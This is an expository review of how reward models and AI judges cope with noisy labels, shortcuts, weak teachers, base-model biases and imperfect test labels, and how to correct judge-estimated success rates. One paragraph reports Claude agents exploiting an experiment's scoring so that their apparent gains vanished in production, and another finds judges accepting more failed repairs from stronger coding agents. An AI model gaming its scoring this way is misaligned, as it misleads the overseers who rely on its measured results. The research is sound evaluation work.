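$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right)$$

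Here $N$ is the number of labels and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the model's internal representations of each kind of example cluster together. With enough labels, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. But if $\gamma$ falls from 2 to 0.1, the first factor grows from 2 to 21, and tolerating the same flip rate requires more than 110 times as many labels. The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, and it assumes that examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer, which is unlikely to hold for preferences about essays.

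In practice, judges can withstand many random errors in their labels, but they lose some accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on comparisons labelled with the winner and how strongly it was preferred, using a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the judge on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. Its accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. With all of them replaced, it was 53.2%, close to guessing.

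Replacing a label at random is milder than reversing it, because three of the seven possible labels still favour the original winner. Replacing three-quarters of the labels reverses about 32% of the preferences and turns another 11% into ties. The team also moved every label one step up or down, which left accuracy at 84.6%. The paper calls these shifts systematic, but their direction is random, and a one-step shift never reverses a preference.

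### Wu's experiments with reversed labels

Wu reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's dataset, varying the share from none to half. Wu then trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Both models judged 8,552 test comparisons whose labels Wu had not changed.

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points and 30% by 4.5, and at 50% its accuracy was no better than chance. Although accuracy fell little at 10%, 11.3% of the verdicts differed from those of the model trained on the original labels. Roughly 6% of all verdicts must have gone from matching the test label to contradicting it, while about 5% went the other way. Some of these verdicts might have changed anyway, since retraining on the same labels can also change verdicts on close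 pairs.

The margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred reply above the rejected one, shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. By the formula above, it should halve at 19% for a pair with $P = 0.9$ and at 25% for very close pairs, so some loss of this kind is expected. Gemma's margin shrank less than it would have if the model had fitted the labels exactly, perhaps because a single pass through the data was not enough for an exact fit. As the errors increased, the models became less confident, but they did not make confident mistakes more often.

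Noise also strengthened the link between a reply's length and its score. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% reversed. Wu gives 0.39 for the models trained on 50% reversed labels, but this is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation at that level was 0.15, because the scores had bunched together near zero. The rank correlation still shows a preference for length. Labels reversed half the time favour long replies no more often than short ones, so this preference must have come from elsewhere, such as the pretrained network.

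Wu then used the judges for best-of-N selection. A generator wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each judge selected the reply it scored highest among the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels provided the gold score. Selecting with a clean judge raised the gold score by 0.335. Selecting with a judge trained on 50% reversed labels raised it by almost nothing, so it was no better than picking at random. Yet every judge's own score rose as N grew. This is bound to happen even if the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32.

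The gold standard was trained on the same dataset as the judges, so the test measures only how much a corrupted judge differs from a clean one and cannot detect any fault they share.

Errors did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the smaller model's signal and changed 40% of its verdicts, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins changed 23%. Wu argues that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. That is plausible when the labels are correct, but it is incomplete because a reversed label on an obvious pair pulls the model very hard in the wrong direction. The test is also harsher than real labelling, because Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas people who cannot tell two replies apart will still pick the better one about half the time.

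### Errors that follow a pattern

Reversing every label of one kind does more damage than random error. By the formula, the order is preserved only where $e$ is below 0.5, and a low average error rate does not guarantee that for every kind of pair. Suppose that the worse reply is the longer one in 20% of pairs, that labellers pick the longer reply in 70% of those pairs, and that they make no mistakes elsewhere. Then 14% of the labels are wrong. A judge that learns the majority verdict for each kind of pair will choose the worse reply in all of the affected pairs, so it will be wrong 20% of the time, more often than its labels. More labels from the same people will only make the judge more certain of those wrong choices.

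A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) allows a comparison of the two kinds of error at the same rate. Twenty random numbers describe each output, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $w^*$. A biased teacher labels pairs using the weights $w^* + \mu v$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bias. The teacher applies these weights without error, so a judge trained on enough of its labels will learn them. If $\theta$ is the angle between the true weights and the teacher's, the two sets of weights rank a share $\theta/\pi$ of pairs differently.

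Suppose the bias is as large as the true weights and at right angles to them. The teacher's weights are then 45 degrees from the true weights, and the teacher mislabels 25% of pairs. A judge trained on these labels will still misorder 25% of pairs after a million labels. If 25% of correct labels had been reversed at random instead, a judge with enough data would learn the true order and misorder almost no pairs.

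*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a rater's state while judging causes errors like the biased teacher's, because it pushes verdicts in one direction on the prompts where it matters and can affect many raters who work under the same conditions. The argument concerns how such errors should behave, and the paper does not measure how common they are.

Many real errors are neither evenly spread nor consistently biased. Pan and colleagues point out that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If the error rate varies but stays below one half for every kind of pair, the judge can still learn the right order. Its margins will then shrink most on the pairs labellers found hardest, and it will need more labels for those pairs to order them correctly.

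### Shortcuts

A judge can also go wrong when every label is correct. It learns to use any feature that predicts the labels, including some that predict them only within one dataset. Researchers call reliance on those dataset-specific features shortcut learning.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by measuring what reward models memorise. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. A comparison's memorisation score is the difference between two averages:

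$$M = \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on it}) - \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{not trained on it})$$

If the judge gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.95 after training on the comparison and 0.40 without it, the score is 0.55. A high score means the judge would not have predicted this verdict from the rest of the data. The team used language models to tag every reply with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and looked for features that were associated with high scores.

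In PRISM, a dataset with replies from 21 chatbots, the strongest factor was which chatbot had written the reply. The judges never saw the chatbots' names but could recognise their styles. They favoured chatbots that people usually preferred, so they did badly on new pairs in which a less popular chatbot had won, and they memorised such pairs when they trained on them. Favouring popular chatbots is reasonable within PRISM, since those chatbots presumably do write better replies on the whole. But it does not help a judge compare two replies from the same chatbot, as it must when selecting among one generator's outputs.

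The other dataset, Community, compares replies from a single model, so the judges could not use this shortcut. They did much worse there on new comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or choice of topics. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The team concludes that the judges memorised something specific to this group, but the data cannot show whether the cause was education or some other difference between the two waves.

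On new comparisons, the judges also tended to pick longer replies and replies that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as when someone had preferred a refusal or a one-word answer. Flattery had little effect overall, but the judges were worse at predicting when people would prefer a reply that accepted the user's framing without question.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the judges memorised easy pairs, in which people had strongly preferred one reply. The judges fitted these pairs very well in training but did hardly any better on similar pairs they had not seen. The team suggests that the Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, because a judge can always lower the loss by widening the gap between two scores that are already in the right order. Another possible reason in PRISM is that the training objective included the strength of each person's preference.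 But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the judges did not receive that information.

These are correlations, and the features explained only a third to two-thirds of the variation in the judges' performance. Each comparison was left out of just five runs, so individual memorisation scores are also imprecise. Repeating the experiment on a smaller scale with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

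### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A judge that learns from a language model's labels may be more capable than the model that supplied them. Researchers study this with a small teacher and a large student. They train the teacher on trusted labels, have it label new examples, and train the student only on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on the trusted labels to estimate the best the student could do, its ceiling. The usual measure of success is

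$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran this experiment with reward models on six preference datasets. One teacher was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and the other a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and each taught a student from its own family with 8 billion. The figures are pairwise accuracies on test data from the same dataset, in per cent:

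| Dataset | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ceiling | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
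| RAIL | 89.2 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 88.8 | 92.0 |

Nine of the twelve students beat their teachers, which contradicts the claim that a judge can never be better than its labels. The other three, all Qwen models, did worse than their teachers. Five students scored above their ceilings, though most of those differences are small enough to be chance. The recovered share can be misleading when the gap is tiny. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen student gained less than one percentage point, but the formula gives a recovery of more than 1,000%.

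A student can beat its teacher if it fails to copy some of the teacher's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a simple kind of student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can express with those features, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part that it cannot. The student's squared error is

$$R = A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2$$

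where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The rest of the teacher's error disappears in training. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the teachers' error lies outside what it can express, and 6 when it lies inside.

By this account, a judge can filter out a teacher's idiosyncratic mistakes but will copy a preference for length, because length is easy to express. A student with more features has a lower $A$ but can copy more of the teacher's errors. The result is exact only for this simple kind of student. A large neural network can express almost any error, so what it copies may depend more on which patterns it learns first.

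Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot tell from unlabelled data whether the student will improve on its teacher. They construct two situations in which the same teachers give the same labels, but the correct labels differ. Training on the first teacher's labels makes the student worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other. To tell which situation they are in, the developer needs some correct labels.

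The benefit also varies with the task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the small model GPT-2 taught a larger student to answer three sets of questions. Trained with a method that encourages confidence in its own answers, the student recovered 61% of the gap on science questions in SciQ and 27% on reading questions in CosmosQA. On the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, it fell below its teacher, with a score of −11%. Using the teacher's labels more selectively raised the three figures to 65%, 35% and 15%.

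*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results from a predictor that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained only on labels rated likely to be correct did nearly as well as students trained on correct answers. All three subjects have known answers, and a developer would probably need some of them to train the predictor.

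Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to improve the training method with AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then spent five more days on the problem, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. However, a companion article from Anthropic says the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the team had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

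Le and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their students on other datasets. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful. But its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was only 54.4%, compared with 61.0% for the same large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels.

Across all such transfers, students scored 6.37 points below a model trained on the target dataset's labels. Most of this gap came from training on a different dataset, since large models trained on the source dataset's original labels also fell 5.22 points short. The weak teacher's labels accounted for the other 1.15 points. The datasets differ in their prompts, replies and instructions to labellers, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

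### What comes from the base model

The same labels can also produce different judges, depending on the base model. In an earlier study, Christian and colleagues asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in each model's vocabulary. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

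*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The team used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The team put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

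For a question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For a question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. But the ten models also differed in size and training, so this comparison alone cannot show that the base model caused the difference.

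The team next looked at the base models themselves, before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B already gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This was true both of the versions tuned to follow instructions and of the original pretrained versions. To find the words on which two models differed most, the team scored each word by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

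where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the word and $q$ is Llama's. The difference of logarithms is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through reinforcement learning. The factor in front keeps words that neither model would say from dominating the list. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the word scores 0.48. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in ten million, the difference of logarithms is larger, but the word scores almost zero. The team compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the difference generally grew with the models' size.

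In the controlled experiment, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. One pair of models learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then levelled off without closing. It narrowed because the labels led the Gemma-based model to raise its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model to raise its scores for communion words such as "families".

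The amount of preference data mattered more than its source. The team trained further pairs of judges on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the difference between the Llama and Gemma judges. That amount was not enough for every base model. A judge built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma judge, and it still differed from both of the others at the largest amount of data.

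Another group built two reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, and trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons, but a wide gap remained between these models too. The group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's values as well. Christian and colleagues did not run an experiment that would separate the method's effect from the base model's.

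Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so this is not label error in the usual sense. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons relevant to this choice, so the judge's preference depends on its base model. Correcting mistaken labels would not change that, though adding comparisons about such values might. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the controlled training used only small models. The team did not train a generator with these judges, so it is unclear how much of the difference would appear in a finished assistant.

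## Testing a judge when the test labels are also imperfect

Developers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels kept out of its training data. These test labels often come from the same people or models as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of error. Random errors in the test labels make good judges look worse than they are, and systematic errors can give a worse judge the highest score.

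### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose a judge picks the better output in a share $a$ of pairs and a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong, with no connection between the two kinds of mistake. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 72.5%. Even a perfect judge would score only 75%.

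The formula can also be written as $m = e + (1-2e)a$, so each point of true accuracy adds only $1-2e$ points to the score. With $e$ at 0.25, a ten-point lead in true accuracy shrinks to five points in the score, and a developer needs at least four times as many test pairs to detect it. The better judge still scores higher on average, as long as $e$ is below 0.5.

A developer who knows the labels' error rate $e$ can recover a judge's true accuracy from its measured accuracy $m$ as $(m-e)/(1-2e)$. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of their labellers' verdicts, and the agreement among those labellers suggested that about one label in six was wrong. With these figures, the reward models' true accuracy would be about 83%. But the formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', and a judge trained on those labellers' verdicts has probably learned to make some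 of the same mistakes.

### Errors that the judge and the test share

In the earlier example of labellers who favour long replies, the worse reply is the longer one in 20% of pairs, and the labellers pick it in 70% of those. A judge that has learned their preference gets all of that 20% wrong. The table compares this judge with one that is always right.

| Judge | True accuracy | Score with one labeller per pair | Score with a majority of many labellers |
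|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Copies the preference for length | 80% | 94% | 100% |

The worse judge scores eight points higher than the better one. Asking more labellers about each pair widens the gap to 20 points, because the majority label is wrong for every affected pair.

The same reversal can happen when a model supplies the answer key for a test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the key is wrong on 16 questions out of 100, and the models under test are right wherever the key is right. A model with 90 correct answers matches the key on 94 questions, because it shares ten of the key's mistakes, while a model with 100 correct answers matches it on only 84. The paper also tests Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3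 70B was right on 79% of the questions, but scoring the ten best models of the time against its answers ranked them in badly the wrong order.

A developer who tries to remove a bias from a judge can run into the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges that favour longer text. The correction helped on a dataset whose human labels do not follow length. It made the judge's results worse on SummEval, where people's scores for summaries have a correlation of 0.79 with length. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, the judge's recall of the two best answers fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52. The paper concludes that length is a genuine sign of quality in these two datasets. That may be true, but the scores would also fall if the test labels shared the judge's bias.

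When a model labels the test data, the judge and the labels are especially likely to share errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used to test a judge, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge's score on those 39 therefore measures its agreement with another model.

Scoring programs also make systematic errors. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which an agent has to call software tools. A program scored each attempt, partly by comparing the agent's calls with a reference list, position by position, so an agent that made two independent calls in the opposite order lost marks even if the result was the same. The program agreed with people on 92.7% of the scores in a sample of 120 hard tasks. When the judges could see the reference list,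 QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with the people. The human sample is small, so chance may explain part of this difference. Still, when the leading judges are only a few points apart, a program that disagrees with people on 7% of scores can easily change which one ranks first.

### RewardBench 2

Developers can also reduce the errors in a test by checking its labels more carefully. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, a public test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, which makes it less likely that a judge met them in training. The six domains have different kinds of label:

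| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | How the team labelled and checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | GPT-4o labelled the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the constraint, and the team checked each item |
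| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right result | The most common result among several models served as the key, and the team checked each item |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a rubric requires | GPT-4o applied the rubric, and the team checked each item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | The wrong answers respond to an altered question, and the team checked the method but not each item |
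| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The team wrote and checked the items by hand, with some help from AI |

One mathematics question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute scalene. All three wrong answers describe the triangle as obtuse, two of them after stating that 80° is greater than 90°.

The factuality labels are the most vulnerable to shared error. If GPT-4o and Claude both judged a false claim to be true, the answer containing it could stay in the test labeled as the correct one. Dropping the items the two models disagreed on must have removed many wrong labels, but it probably also removed some of the hardest questions.

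In every RewardBench 2 domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the judge has to score the correct one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a test with pairs. A judge that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading judges scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, though the new prompts are also more difficult.

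Ties questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many correct answers. A judge does well if it scores all of them above all of the wrong ones, and if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one item on precise instructions, which has fewer items, counts about three times as much as one on focus.

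Skywork-Reward-V2 had the top score in 2025, 84.1, followed by LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, at 82.1. Skywork's judge scored 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 on precise instructions. In *Skill-RM* (June 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues reported that their judge, which uses rubrics, reference answers and code checkers as each case requires, beat conventional judges on tests of reward models.

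Newer scores are not always comparable with the 2025 table. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties questions and uses another 500 items to develop its method, so it tests judges on 1,263 of the original 1,865. Removing only the Ties questions would widen Skywork's 2025 lead over LMUnit from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a judge is in practice. For best-of-N selection, they had a generator write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many answers right that it mattered little which one was picked, so the correlation could be lower with a newer generator.

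The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. The team used 17 reward models to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before this training. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns come from different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward model's base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Generator with best-of-16 | Generator after reinforcement learning |
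|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A very low score predicted poor training results. But among reward models from the generator's own family, trained on similar prompts, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 produced nearly the same result. The highest-scoring judge, built on Llama, was the best of the 17 at picking answers but barely improved the generator in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same family as the generator, and they recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring judge rather than using the judge itself. Other accuracy benchmarks showed the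 same pattern. All of these benchmarks count every wrong verdict equally, regardless of how much it would harm training.

A good score on RewardBench 2 does not mean that a judge can predict one person's taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to each question, one that follows a particular user's wishes and one that deliberately ignores them. The Skywork judge that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 picked the right answer 67–72% of the time, depending on the topic. The best judge tested, Gemini 3 Flash, managed 72–76%. The judges did not see the user's history, so some mistakes were unavoidable. But human raters also found the answers that ignored the user's wishes less helpful, scoring them about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9 for the others, so a judge could beat chance on general quality alone.

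### Correcting a judged success rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a generator's outputs are good. The share that the judge accepts, $q$, is a biased estimate of the true share, $p$. The judge accepts good outputs at its true positive rate, TPR, and bad ones at its false positive rate, FPR:

$$q = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

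$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If it accepts 41% of a generator's outputs, the true success rate is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction for language models used as judges. The formula for accuracy under noisy test labels is the special case where both error rates equal $e$.

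The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Its uncorrected rate would be 30% for a generator that never succeeds and 90% for one that always does. The rate would be too high for generators with a true success rate below 75% and too low for those above 75%.

False acceptances matter most when successes are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the other pairs. Correcting for these errors barely changed a raw match rate of about 20%, but it would lower a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%, because slightly more than half of those apparent matches would be false.

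Developers have to estimate the two error rates from outputs with trusted labels, and the correction magnifies any mistake in the estimates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to $1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2$. For the judge in the first example, this roughly doubles the variance. If TPR and FPR differ by only 0.2, the variance is 25 times as large.

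### Error rates that change with the generator

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates still hold for the outputs under test. Suppose the developer in the first example releases a new generator whose true success rate is still 30%, but whose bad outputs are more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them, up from 20%. The judge then accepts 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 48%, of all outputs. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 40%. The corrected estimate is ten points too high, while the uncorrected rate rises by only seven points.

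Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general formula for this error. If the old version's success rate is known, carrying its error rates over to the new version gives an error of

$$\frac{\Delta\text{TPR} \cdot p + \Delta\text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}{\text{TPR}_{\text{old}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $p$ is the new version's true success rate and each $\Delta$ is the change in an error rate between versions. In the example, this is 0.07 / 0.70, or 0.10.

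In September 2026, Li measured how much these rates change in practice, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents repair real software. All 35 agents ran in the same simple framework, mostly with different language models. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) saw the problem description and the agent's code change for 250 tasks. Li compared their verdicts with the results of running each project's tests.

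The judges' false positive rates varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of an agent's failed repairs, and GPT-6 Sol between 2% and 69%. The judges accepted a larger share of failures from better agents. Even on the same tasks, their false positive rates were 21–26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents. The pattern also appeared in eight submissions built on a different framework, though for the same 250 tasks.

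Li tested one possible explanation, that the agent's closing message persuaded the judges, by showing them the message. This did not measurably raise their acceptance of failed repairs. Faulty tests might also explain the pattern, since tests sometimes reject good repairs. GPT-5.5, given the project's own repair as a guide, disputed the test result for 23% of the sampled failures that most of the judges had accepted. But these disputes were no more common for stronger agents, and adjusting for them lowered the average false positive rates by only two to four points. GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' mistakes, and no person has reviewed the disputed repairs.

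Li then looked at 20 pairs of successive versions, such as the same agent with an older and a newer model. The judges' estimates of the improvement were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's success rate with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. In 35% of the cases, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to the nearer of those limits.

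Part of this damage is sampling noise. The typical difference between TPR and FPR was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied every error by roughly three to five. To measure the effect of noise alone, Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. The correction raised their error by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before finishing. On the outputs it did judge, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

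Uncorrected verdicts are also unreliable for close comparisons. The judges ranked the 35 agents in broadly the right order, but in eight of the 60 comparisons their verdicts showed a significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered the share of repairs that passed the tests by 0.4 percentage points, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points.

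On another test, τ-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests, GPT-6 Sol clearly reversed the official ranking of two models. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by nine points on the official score, which checks the final state of a database. GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o almost 18 points higher than Claude. The written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting Claude's work often included these violations. The official score doesn't measure compliance with the rule. Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong therefore depends on whether the developer cares about the policy or only about the outcome.

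Some developers monitor a judge by having it periodically rescore the same set of labelled outputs. This can reveal a change in the judge, but not a problem caused by a new generator's outputs, because none of them are in the set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between types of output. But a developer still needs some trusted labels for a new generator's outputs to check whether the rates have changed for that generator.

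### How many labels a judge can save

A developer who has those labels does not need to carry error rates over from an older version. People can label a random sample of $n$ outputs from the new generator while the judge scores a much larger number. The average gap between the people's verdicts and the judge's on the sample then corrects the judge's overall rate:

$$\hat{p} = \text{judge's rate on all other outputs} + \text{average of (person's verdict} - \text{judge's verdict) on the sample}$$

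Suppose the judge accepts 48% of 10,000 outputs. In a further sample of 100, it accepts 50 and people accept 31, a difference of 19 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 48% gives an estimate that people would accept 29% of the generator's outputs. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives an unbiased estimate whatever the judge's faults, because the sample comes from the same generator as the 10,000 outputs.

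The judge is useful here only if it makes the estimate more precise than the 100 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much precision it can add. They allow the developer to give the judge's verdicts the best possible weight, and an unlimited number of them. With a correlation of $r$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth, $n$ labels are then worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

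labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and a generator that succeeds 30% of the time, $r$ is 0.65 and 100 labels are worth 174. If the FPR rises to 0.3, they are worth only 143.

Their main theorem shows that $r^2$ cannot exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's outputs are. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many outputs it scores.

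High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is useful for this purpose. Suppose the generator succeeds 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find. In the best case, it rejects every failure and an equal number of good outputs, so half of its rejections are wrong. Here $r^2$ is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth 180. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information, so the 100 labels are worth only 100.

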